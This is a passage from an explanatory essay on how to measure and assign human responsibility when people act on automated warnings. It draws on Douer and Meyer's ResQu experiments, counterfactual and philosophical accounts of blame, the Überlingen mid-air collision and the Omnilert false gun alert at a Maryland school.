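In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. In each trial, they saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it represented an intact item or a defective one. Defective items, which made up 40% of the total, tended to be longer, but the two ranges overlapped. A small square, red for "defective" or green for "intact", showed the advisory system's classification. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

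For half the students, the lengths overlapped heavily, which limited their sensitivity to 1. For the others, the lengths were easier to tell apart, with a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked through 100 trials with a poor system (sensitivity 1, right 69% of the time) and 100 with a good one (sensitivity 2.3, right 87% of the time). The first 50 trials with each were practice.

The second experiment gave 30 other students the difficult version of the task and two systems with a sensitivity of 2.3. One system's threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other had such a loose threshold that it showed red in 80% of trials, and only about half of those warnings were true.

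| Students' sensitivity | System | Rational share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Good, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Good, very loose threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the pattern well. Students contributed less when the system was better and more when they were better themselves. The loose threshold greatly increased the weaker students' share, as predicted, even though the system was as sensitive as before. A truck warning light that comes on too often would probably also leave more of the decision to the driver.

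Across the six rows, the correlation between the rational and measured shares was 0.98. This was calculated from six averages and shows only that the two shares rise and fall together. The rational shares range from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares range only from 43% to 85%. When the rational share rose by ten percentage points, the measured share typically rose by about six.

The model's predictions were most clearly wrong when weaker students worked with the good system. A rational student would have overruled the system in only one or two trials out of 100, but these students' average thresholds suggest that they overruled it in about ten. Together, the students and the system reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. The second experiment reproduced this result.

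Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their ability. This is plausible and agrees with earlier findings that people who perform poorly tend to do so. But inconsistent judgment would also raise the measured share. If a student judges the same length differently from one trial to the next, the system's verdict predicts the student's answers less well, and the formula attributes the difference to the student.

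The students' feelings about their contribution correlated closely with the measured shares (0.94), but a statistical analysis suggested that these feelings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. The three questions covered contribution, such as whether students had relied more on the system than on their own ability, but not whether they would deserve blame for a mistake.

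### Drivers the measure cannot tell apart

If the share is supposed to measure how much of a decision was the driver's own, it should give sensible results for unusual drivers too. The table applies the formula to five invented ones.

| Driver | Brakes with light on | Brakes with light off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the light | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Mostly follows it, as in the worked case | 90% | 5% | 0.42 |
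| Always does the opposite | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Brakes at random | 22% | 22% | 1 |
| Never looks at the light but checks the mirrors well | 79% | 6% | 0.55 |

The driver who brakes at random scores 1, the highest possible share. The light has no effect on this driver, so all the variation in braking comes from the driver. This is defensible as a statement about causes, but the random driver doesn't exercise the best judgement or deserve the most credit when things go well. A high share can be due to skill, stubbornness or chance.

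A driver who always does the opposite of what the warning light advises scores 0, the same as one who always obeys it, because an observer who sees the light can predict both drivers' actions perfectly. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a driver who crosses the path of every cyclist the system detects from one who waits for them.

The last driver, who never looks at the light, shows another problem with the share. Suppose there is a cyclist in 20% of situations, and the light and the driver each detect 95% of cyclists and give false alarms in 5% of the other situations. The light has no influence on the driver, but the share is only 0.55 because the two usually agree, as both are responding to the same cyclists. If both were always right, the share would be 0.

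Douer and Meyer call the share the person's "unique" contribution, and the result is right in that sense, because a driver who always agrees with the light adds nothing that the light could not have supplied. The share measures how replaceable the driver is. The formula alone cannot show whether the light influenced the driver, because it uses only how often each action occurs with each signal.

A driver who never brakes has no score at all, since both entropies are zero and zero divided by zero is undefined.

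The measure also needs stable probabilities that someone can estimate. Douer and Meyer state this condition and suggest measuring the share repeatedly until it settles. In the laboratory, 50 practice trials were enough, but a truck driver's habits may keep changing for months as trust in the warning light grows or fades. Warnings are also rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 right turns, the strict threshold produces only 66 warnings in a working year, and the driver's habits may have changed by then.

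### Judging a single event

An average can be misleading in a crash investigation, which usually concerns one decision. In one scenario from the cheese factory, a colleague had filled the tank half an hour before the alert, and a full tank lasts four hours on average. An operator who knew this would have had much better evidence than a 90% reliable memory. Obeying the alert could then have been a mistake, even though obeying is the best policy on average.

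*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two further measures for a single event in which the person made the final choice. The first is the person's share in forming the belief on which the decision rested, and the second is how reasonable the action was given that belief.

Douer and Meyer begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals, after failing to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned. Since fraud detection systems give many false alarms, Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. They do not calculate an answer for UBS. Doing so would require the system's error rates and an estimate of how well employees could detect fraud without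 it.

The paper uses an invented example in which hazards are present in 20% of situations. The system has a sensitivity of 2.0, detects 69% of hazards and gives false alarms in 7% of harmless situations. The person's sensitivity is 1.5. The system warns of a hazard, but what the person sees strongly suggests there is none. The person ignores the warning, and the hazard turns out to be real.

Before any evidence, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 4. A warning is about ten times as likely with a hazard as without one, so it multiplies the odds by about ten. What the person sees is about 30 times as likely without a hazard as with one, so it divides the odds by about 30.

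| Evidence used | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|
| None (base rate) | 20% |
| The warning alone | 72% |
| The person's own observation alone | 1% |
| Both together | 8% |

The combined belief of 8% is much closer to the person's 1% than to the system's 72%. To measure how close, Douer and Meyer use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for opposite certainties. For two beliefs P and Q with average M, it is

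D(P,Q) = √(½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information is lost when M replaces the original belief. For a hazard with probability p under P and m under M, it is

KL(P‖M) = p × log₂(p ÷ m) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − m))

The average of 8% and 72% is 40%. The two divergences from this average are 0.38 and 0.30, so the distance between the combined belief and the system's belief is the square root of 0.34, or 0.58. The same calculation gives a distance of 0.16 between the combined belief and the person's own. The person's share is

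distance from the system's belief ÷ sum of both distances = 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.16)

which comes to 79% with unrounded distances. The person supplied most of the information behind the decision, despite being the less sensitive detector in general, because this particular observation was so clear.

The second measure requires payoffs. In the example, a correct response is worth 10 points whether or not there is a hazard, a needless response to a false alarm is worth −10, and a miss is worth −20. (The paper once prints the payoff for a miss as 20, but its calculation uses −20.) At a hazard probability of 8%, the expected values are

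acting on the warning: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

ignoring the warning: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

Reasonableness is e raised to the value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the value of the best available action. Ignoring the warning was the best action, so it scores 1 (fully reasonable), while acting on it would have scored e⁻¹⁶, which is almost zero. The person made the right choice but was unlucky, which would happen 8% of the time with the same evidence.

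### How far the new measures help

Together, these measures distinguish cases that the average share does not. Suppose the person in the example had decided by tossing a coin. Ignoring the warning would still score 1, while obeying it would score almost 0. The second measure therefore distinguishes a good choice from a bad one, but not judgement from luck, because someone who ignores the warning on a coin toss gets the same two scores as the person who thought carefully.

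The calculation behind the 79% also assumes that the person combined both sources correctly, because nobody can observe what the person believed. It requires the base rate, the system's error rates and the strength of the evidence the person saw. An investigator can perhaps get the error rates from the manufacturer, but usually has to rely on the driver to judge how strong that evidence was. The driver's memory may be as unreliable as that of the pilots in the cockpit experiments.

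Reasonableness is nearly always close to 0 or 1. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the worse of two actions scores 78%, but only because the expected values are about a quarter of a point apart. The score also depends on the units used for the payoffs. Dividing all the payoffs in the main example by ten leaves the choice the same in every important respect, but raises the score for obeying the warning from practically 0 to 20%. An intermediate score therefore means little unless there is an independent reason for choosing the scale.

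The choice of whose payoffs to use matters more. Douer and Meyer use the values that the person places on each outcome. With the payoffs in their paper, acting makes sense only if the probability of a hazard is above 40%. If hitting a cyclist is 499 times as bad as stopping needlessly, a driver should stop at any probability above 0.2%, and ignoring a warning at 8% would score almost 0. But a driver who cares little about cyclists could have payoffs that make ignoring the same warning "reasonable". An investigator would have to replace the driver's values with ones that a driver ought to have, which the formula does not provide.

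The measures also take the driver's information as given. Suppose the light is off and a driver turns without looking in the mirrors. With the strict threshold from the earlier example, the probability of a conflict is about 1 in 2,480. The driver has no evidence beyond the light, so their share in the belief is 0. If a collision is 499 times as bad as waiting, turning also scores as fully reasonable, even though the driver made the mistake of not looking. Investigators could include looking as a separate action with its own benefits and drawbacks, but then they would have to decide which earlier choices count as part of the event.

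### What could each party have prevented?

Other researchers ask whether the outcome would have been different if someone had acted differently. In an older model that Douer and Meyer discuss, a person's responsibility is 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make that person's action decisive. If eleven people vote unanimously, five others would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is one sixth. If a driver could have prevented a collision by waiting, N is 0 and the driver's responsibility is 1, whatever the light showed. Douer and Meyer reject this model for their purpose because it deals only with known actions and certain outcomes.

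Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, account for chance when attributing responsibility. In their example, two automated vehicles crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. The first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop if it had braked, and the second a 60% chance.

One way to divide responsibility for a crash is to compare what happened with what would have happened if one or both vehicles had taken the best possible action to avoid it.

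| Who brakes | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither (what happened) | 1 |
| Only the first vehicle | 0.2 |
| Only the second vehicle | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.12 |

They then use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could be added. The first vehicle's failure to brake raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it does not, for an average increase of 0.64. The second vehicle's failure to brake raises it from 0.12 to 0.2 if the first brakes, and from 0.6 to 1 if it does not, for an average increase of 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that the snow would have caused a crash even if both had braked.

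Both vehicles did the same thing, but the first has the larger share because it was better able to stop. Mu and Najib measure how far a different action could have prevented the harm. ResQu does not take this into account, since it measures how far the warning predicts the action.

The difference is clearest for a driver who always follows the light. Suppose the light fails to come on for a cyclist, and the driver turns and hits the cyclist. ResQu gives the driver a share of 0. If we apply Mu and Najib's method with the light and the driver as the two parties, each gets a share of one half, because the light could have prevented the collision by coming on and the driver could have prevented it by waiting.

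That seems closer to how people think about accidents, but it sets a very demanding standard. The driver could have prevented the collision by waiting at every junction, even with no sign of a cyclist. Mu and Najib's calculation uses the best possible alternative without considering its drawbacks or whether the driver had any reason to choose it. Their model also lets each party's strategy depend on the actual state of the world, so it leaves out the driver's main difficulty, which is not knowing whether a cyclist is there.

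A more realistic comparison is with what would normally have happened without the system. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, define blameworthiness as the increase in the probability of a bad outcome compared with a reference policy. They tested this on chest X-rays with an AI that diagnoses pneumonia by itself when it is confident and refers the case to a doctor when it is not. Under the reference policy, the doctor diagnosed every case. A stronger AI model stood in for the doctor, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about real doctors.

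The combined system made 158 errors. The "doctor" would have avoided 73 of them, and Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designers of the mechanism for requesting help responsible for those. The "doctor" would also have made the other 85. The AI had asked for help in two of these cases, so they hold the doctor responsible. In the other 83 it had not asked, so they hold the AI and the designers responsible, even though asking would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and justify it by the standard that a responsible AI should meet. The method therefore assigns responsibility for those 83 errors by what the AI should have done, regardless of whether its failure to ask caused them.

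For a truck, the reference could be a driver with mirrors and no warning light. If that driver would also have missed the cyclist, the lack of a warning made no difference. If the driver would have looked more carefully without the light, the lack of a warning contributed to the collision. This comparison would capture the main danger of relying on the light to stay off when the road is clear, but it requires knowing how the same driver would have behaved without the system.

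*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) examines how a machine's influence reaches the outcome. In its example, an AI suggests treatments for intensive-care patients, and a supervising clinician can overrule it. The method isolates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through the clinician's later decisions. If a system only warns, its whole effect passes through the person, so there is little to separate. The method would be more useful for a truck that both warns the driver and brakes on its own.

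Another measure leaves out warnings and beliefs altogether. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, calculate how far one road user's movement reduces the safe options of another. They compare the actual movement with the one that people would normally expect in that situation:

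responsibility = (safe options after the expected move − safe options after the actual move) ÷ safe options after the expected move

Suppose a cyclist could safely carry out 80 of 100 possible manoeuvres if a truck waited, but only 20 if it turned. Turning removes 60 of the 80 safe manoeuvres, so the truck driver's responsibility for the cyclist's path is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. Unlike ResQu, this measure can be calculated for every moment of an encounter, even if no collision follows. It has a known weakness when several road users block the same person. If a car on the other side would have removed the cyclist's last safe options anyway, both drivers can score 0, because neither driver's action makes a difference on its own.

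George and colleagues deliberately leave out what anyone knew. Their result depends heavily on which move is expected. The truck driver's turn scores 0.75 if the driver should have waited, but 0 if people would expect a driver with clear mirrors and no warning light to turn.

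## When a person deserves blame for following or ignoring a warning

Suppose two truck drivers turn right while the cyclist warning light is on, and each hits a bicycle. One was running late and took the risk. The other saw a cyclist stop and wave the truck through, assumed that cyclist had triggered the light, and didn't see a second one behind. Most people would blame the first driver more, but a measure based on what each driver could have prevented treats them alike, because either could have avoided the collision by waiting.

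### Control and knowledge

Aristotle excused people who acted under compulsion or because of ignorance. Similarly, under most later accounts of moral responsibility, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have found out, that it might happen.

A person can be influenced and still be in control. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, hold people responsible if they had normal abilities and acted in normal circumstances. They allow an excuse when exceptional circumstances prevented someone from doing what they should have done. Lack of time can be such a circumstance. If the first signal comes too late for the truck to stop, the driver can still brake but can't prevent the collision, so any blame must be for something earlier, such as taking the turn too fast or not checking the mirror.

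Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even if they could not have done otherwise. The philosopher Kiener retells the standard example in *AI and Responsibility*: a neuroscientist stands ready to make someone perform an act but never has to, because the person does it unprompted. Similarly, a truck driver who sees a cyclist and brakes deserves credit, even if the truck's automatic braking would have stopped it anyway. Responsibility seems to depend on whether the act came from the person's own decision.

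A person's feeling that they had no control is weak evidence of whether they deserve blame. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites evidence that people feel less in control when they see an AI as acting for itself, even if their actual control is the same.

The knowledge condition covers both whether a cyclist is there and how far to trust the warning light. A driver can be right about one and wrong about the other.

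### Four ways to respond

A driver who waits when a warning light correctly signals a cyclist has responded as the role requires, and there is no harm to blame anyone for. How much credit the driver deserves is less clear. A driver who also looks and sees the cyclist has protected the cyclist by paying attention. One who stopped looking months ago and waits only because of the light is still neglecting a duty, and is lucky that the light worked.

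A truck driver who cannot tell false warnings from true ones hardly deserves blame for following a false one and losing a few seconds. A cheese-factory operator who pumps detergent into good milk after an alert does real damage, but hardly deserves blame either if that kind of alert is almost always right, because the decision was sound. This excuse gets weaker as the action becomes more dangerous and the time to check gets longer. People should check whatever they have time to check before they operate on a patient or send armed police to a school because of an alert.

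Someone who ignores a true warning may have a good reason, a bad one or none. The late driver had control and knew the risk. A driver who is tired of false alarms is harder to judge. With the loose threshold in the earlier example, only one warning in 27 is true, so this driver was right to think the light was probably wrong. But that is a poor reason to turn, because if each wait takes five seconds, waiting for all 27 warnings takes just over two minutes and avoids one conflict with a cyclist. The false alarms may still reduce the blame a little, since few people can take the 500th as seriously as the first, and whoever chose the threshold shares some responsibility.

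A driver who fails to look because the warning light is off usually has full control over whether to look, since a glance takes a second. The driver's likely excuse is not knowing that the system could miss someone behind a row of parked cars. That excuse is weak because drivers already had a duty to look before cars had warning lights.

But suppose the cyclist was somewhere the mirrors do not show, so looking would not have helped. The driver still neglected a duty and deserves blame for not looking, but it is hard to see how they could deserve blame for the death.

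### What the person could know at the time

A person responding to a warning does not yet know whether it is true, even though this is clear to everyone after a crash. A fair judgement therefore has to start from what that person knew or could have found out at the time.

Whether a person deserves blame for following or ignoring a warning should depend on what they could have known when they decided, mainly because nobody can act on information that does not exist yet. By Douer and Meyer's numerical measure, ignoring a warning can be fully reasonable even if the hazard turns out to be real. Blaming the person in such a case would amount to demanding that they reason worse next time.

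What a person could have found out matters as much as what they knew. Otherwise, a driver could avoid blame by never looking. The standard therefore includes whatever a careful person in the same position would have learned in the time available, which is quite a lot for a driver at a red light but very little for one in the middle of a turn.

Outcomes do seem to matter, which is a problem for this view. If two drivers turn without looking and only one kills a cyclist, people react very differently to them, and that difference is not obviously a mistake. One solution is to judge the choice separately from its outcome. Both drivers chose equally badly, so they deserve equal blame for the choice, but only the driver who killed the cyclist owes something to the cyclist's family. This seems right, though some philosophers think bad luck can also make a person more blameworthy.

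### Blame for earlier choices

A drunk driver may have too little control to avoid a crash but is still to blame for it. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, on the grounds that they could have stayed sober. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". Someone who lacks control or knowledge at the crucial moment can still deserve blame if an earlier choice led to that lack, provided that they had control when they made the choice and could foresee the kind of harm it might lead to. They need not have foreseen the particular harm.

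A driver who switches off the collision warning because it is annoying, and then hits a cyclist it would have detected, cannot use the lack of a warning as an excuse. Under the UN rules, the warning comes back on the next time the vehicle starts, so a driver who never wants to hear it has to switch it off every time, which makes the blame easier to trace.

Blame is harder to assign when a person fails to learn the system's limits. Few drivers could remember a list of failure conditions as long as Kia's, and a manufacturer shouldn't be able to shift the blame to drivers by printing one. It is fairer to expect drivers to remember only that the absence of a warning does not mean the way is clear.

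Tracing blame back to an earlier decision works least well for habits. A driver may stop checking the mirrors over several months without ever deciding to, and may never have been in a position to foresee the result. The driver could still have checked the mirrors each time, but a haulage firm may be better able to foresee the problem, because the tendency to stop checking is well known and hard to notice in oneself.

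### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU). The case is hard because the Tupolev's crew ignored a correct warning to obey a person.

Both aircraft had a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS. Unlike the truck's light, TCAS also selects the manoeuvre. When two aircraft are on a collision course, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call these instructions resolution advisories. The crews still have to fly the manoeuvres themselves.

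The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend quickly. According to Learmount, an aviation journalist, the crew obeyed within seven seconds. As they descended, their TCAS issued an advisory to climb. One pilot pointed this out, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Seven seconds after the advisory, the controller repeated the instruction, which may have persuaded the crew to keep descending. The 757's crew had immediately followed their own advisory to descend, so both aircraft were now descending. The Tupolev's TCAS called for a steeper climb 28 seconds after its first advisory, and the aircraft collided eight seconds later.

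The Tupolev's crew had control, since they could have climbed, but they lacked knowledge. They had two contradictory instructions and very little time to work out that the 757 was descending too. The 757's crew reported their descent by radio, but only 13 seconds before the collision. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the 757 was to their right, when it was to their left. The Tupolev crew's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid.

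FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the inquiry found the international rules ambiguous, so national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. In *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, Albright (2012), a pilot, recalls that Americans tended to blame the Russian pilots. Albright considers this unfair because US rules clearly told crews to follow TCAS, but the international rules did not. An American crew that did the same thing would therefore have deserved more blame.

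The inquiry's report, quoted by FlightGlobal, explains why a clear rule was so important. The system's design allows only one response to an advisory, which is to follow it, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions. Because the two advisories are coordinated, a crew that uses its own judgement also removes the other crew's protection. In the truck, by contrast, a driver who looks as well as following the light only adds to the cyclist's safety.

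The inquiry also criticised how Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, ran its night shifts. The controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens but could not reach Zurich by phone. Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

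In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. It gave three managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth person. The controller was never tried. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed him in 2004.

Since the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003, pilots have had to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This makes blame easier to judge, because crews have a good excuse for following a wrong advisory and need an unusually good reason to defy any advisory. The people who wrote the rule also become responsible for the rare cases in which obeying it does harm.

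Regulators could perhaps have written the rule sooner. Albright describes a near-collision over Japan 17 months earlier, in nearly identical circumstances, between two airliners carrying 677 people. Regulators who knew of that incident had a chance to foresee that a controller and the warning system could give conflicting instructions. The Tupolev's crew first faced that conflict 36 seconds before the collision.

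### When nobody seems to be at fault

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn. Traditionally, the manufacturer is responsible if a machine is defective, and the operator if it is badly used. But Matthias argued that if a machine changes its behaviour through learning, its makers can't predict what it will do and its operators can't control it. He concluded that neither meets the conditions for responsibility, so society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

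A responsibility gap can arise even with an advisory system, where a person always makes the final decision. A driver is blameless if they check the mirrors, get no warning and hit a cyclist whom the mirrors could not show. If the detector is a trained neural network that passed every test, its engineers may be unable to explain why it missed the cyclist, and they may be blameless too.

The best reply is that people can foresee errors without predicting any particular one. A manufacturer whose detector misses 5% of conflicts can expect the detector to miss some cyclists, even though nobody can say which. The manufacturer chooses to sell the system anyway and must be able to justify that choice. The choice may well be justified if drivers would miss more conflicts without the system. In that case, the death of a cyclist the detector missed is a terrible accident for which nobody deserves blame,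 as can happen with a sudden brake failure. There is no responsibility gap in such a case, because a gap exists only when somebody ought to be blamed and nobody can be.

Some writers welcome such gaps because they may spare individuals from unfair blame. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) discuss this view in *What's my role?* but reject leaving gaps unexamined, since an organisation that doesn't work out who was supposed to do what can't learn from an accident. They propose mapping everyone's tasks before a system goes into use. This would make it harder to mistake a neglected task for bad luck, though it wouldn't produce someone to blame where nobody was at fault.

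### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Ryan and colleagues similarly use "liability sink" for operators who take the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand.

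Warnings make it especially easy to blame the person who received them. If a system records its alerts, a driver who ignored a correct one leaves clear evidence, because the log shows when the light came on and that the truck kept moving. The same log may contain the hundreds of false alarms that taught the driver to ignore the light, but an investigator has to look for them. A company can also protect itself from blame by lowering the threshold for warnings, since the system will then miss fewer hazards and give more warnings that someone else failed to heed.

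Elish's idea of the crumple zone can't by itself show that blame is misplaced, because someone with limited control can still deserve some of it. The students in the 1999 cockpit experiment could have looked at the gauges, and a driver who turns in front of a visible cyclist could have seen the cyclist. Before calling someone a crumple zone, we have to establish what they could have done and known. The idea is more useful as a reason to ask the same question about people further from the event.

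### Meaningful human control

To avoid both problems, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

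For the truck, "the system" is best taken to include the driver. It meets the tracking condition if a cyclist's presence reliably keeps the truck from turning, and fails it if drivers have learned to ignore the warning light. The tracing condition is harder for the driver to meet, because the driver rarely knows how the detector works or what threshold triggers the light, and the engineer who does know isn't in the cab.

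On this account, reducing a pilot's discretion can increase human control. A pilot who must follow every TCAS advisory has less freedom than the Tupolev's crew had, but when both crews obey, the movements of the two aircraft better reflect everyone's shared reason to avoid a collision. The objection that the 2003 rule takes the human out of the decision is therefore mistaken.

A serious objection is that the tracing condition requires only one person. An organisation could satisfy it on paper by training an operator, having them sign that they understand the system, and then giving them two seconds to act. The organisation would then be creating a moral crumple zone as a matter of policy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that such an operator lacks the required understanding or capacity, and that tracking would fail too. But both conditions come in degrees, and the theory sets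 no threshold for either. It is more useful for identifying what is wrong with a design than for deciding how much blame a particular driver deserves.

### Answerable without fault

Kiener denies that there is a gap and argues that there is an "abundance" of responsibility. Kiener begins with another truck driver, imagined by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Duff's idea of answerability can apply even here, because it separates having to explain oneself from being to blame. For Kiener, people are morally answerable for a harm, even without fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Anyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people, so the driver must answer to the child's parents.

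The driver's answer may be short. He can say that he took every precaution and that the accident was beyond his control, and acknowledge his part in it. But he can't dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would disrespect the family. Kiener supports this with an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I fail to take my children to the beach as I should have, my reason for taking them remains, and I ought to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. In the same way, a driver who tried to avoid hitting people and failed still owes the family the next best thing.

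Many people, including engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users, meet these conditions when an AI system contributes to a death. Kiener rejects the idea that each additional responsible person leaves less responsibility for the rest. Someone whose contribution was small may have a weaker obligation to answer, but is still answerable. A driver's causal share of 0.42 therefore doesn't determine how much of an explanation the driver owes the family.

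Not all philosophers accept this. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver did not decide to hit anyone and has no reason to drive differently in future, so on this view he has nothing to answer for. A stronger objection is that Matthias was asking who deserves blame, which is a different question from who has a duty to explain themselves. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both missing and needed. If everyone involved gives an honest account, blame is needed only when those accounts reveal a fault.

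That reply is largely convincing for accidents without fault. It helps less when many people each made a small mistake, because a family may hear twenty sincere explanations and still not know whether anyone did wrong. Kiener also sets aside the problem of omissions, but failures with warning systems are very often omissions, such as when a sensor gives no alert, a driver doesn't look, or a manager doesn't arrange a second controller.

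Kiener argues that when many people are responsible, there are in practice too many to hold them all answerable, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. This seems too pessimistic. The Überlingen inquiry examined the conduct of two crews, a controller, a company and an international regulator, and a court then singled out four people based on what each had done. Asking many people for an explanation is slow and expensive, but accident investigators do it regularly.

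### A false alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025 a 16-year-old was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert software that searches camera images for guns. The software flagged him, and police arrived with guns drawn, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. In a lawsuit over the incident, four students say officers handcuffed all of them.

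The table shows how the alert passed from person to person. The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), and the information about what Omnilert's staff did comes from Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Reviewed the software's alert and forwarded it |
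| 7:05–7:06 | The school system's safety director, a safety manager and a police liaison | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

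Omnilert's staff had little reason to hold the image back. Their job is to pass on possible guns for others to judge, and missing a real one could be catastrophic. Citing an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filters out 96% of the objects the software flags. Of the alerts that reach the schools, fewer than 1% require notifying the police. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would need police. According to the lawsuit, the software gave this image a 90% probability of showing a gun. If so, anyone who trusted that figure would have been badly misled about what an alert usually means.

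The three people who cancelled the alert did what the procedure required, in about two minutes. The principal was not supposed to decide anything, because principals receive alerts and cancellations only for information and should contact the central safety staff if they are worried.

The Baltimore Banner reports what the principal told the inspector general. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message.

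The principal clearly had control, and could have learned of the cancellation by going back to the messages. But someone who believes that a student outside may have a gun has a strong reason to hurry, and nothing on the enlarged image showed that colleagues had already ruled it out. Training might have helped. The school system told investigators that administrators had received it in person, but the school system had no attendance records to prove it. The principal seems to deserve some blame for not checking, but much less than for seeing the cancellation and calling anyway.

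The patrol officers knew even less, because the alert had become a report of a person with a weapon by the time it reached them. Their department's liaison had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before they arrived, and ten members of the department had received the original notification. Apparently this information did not reach the patrol officers, who would not have drawn their guns if they had known it. Whether they deserve blame for how they treated the students once they arrived is a separate question, since false information does not excuse everything that people do because of it.

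ABC 17 News reports that Omnilert expressed regret and stressed that its system is meant to refer possible threats to people for review. That is true, and the review did work at first, but human review is a poor defence if the product makes its result easy to miss. The school system's first response also focused mainly on people, promising reminders and training. Both responses draw attention to the principal, much as Elish's theory would predict.

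The inspector general also recommends that staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the school system reconsider how many people receive them. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a further finding that the schools lose control over an alert once the police are involved. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers, recommends that cancellations go into the dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Either measure would probably have prevented the armed response, even if the principal had made the same mistake.

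The choice of threshold is harder to fix. A few weeks later, another alert brought police to Parkville High School, where they found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but cause the system to miss more guns. Matthews describes a separate lawsuit alleging that Omnilert's system failed to detect a handgun before a fatal shooting at a school in Nashville in January 2025. Neither the principal nor the patrol officers chose how to balance these errors.

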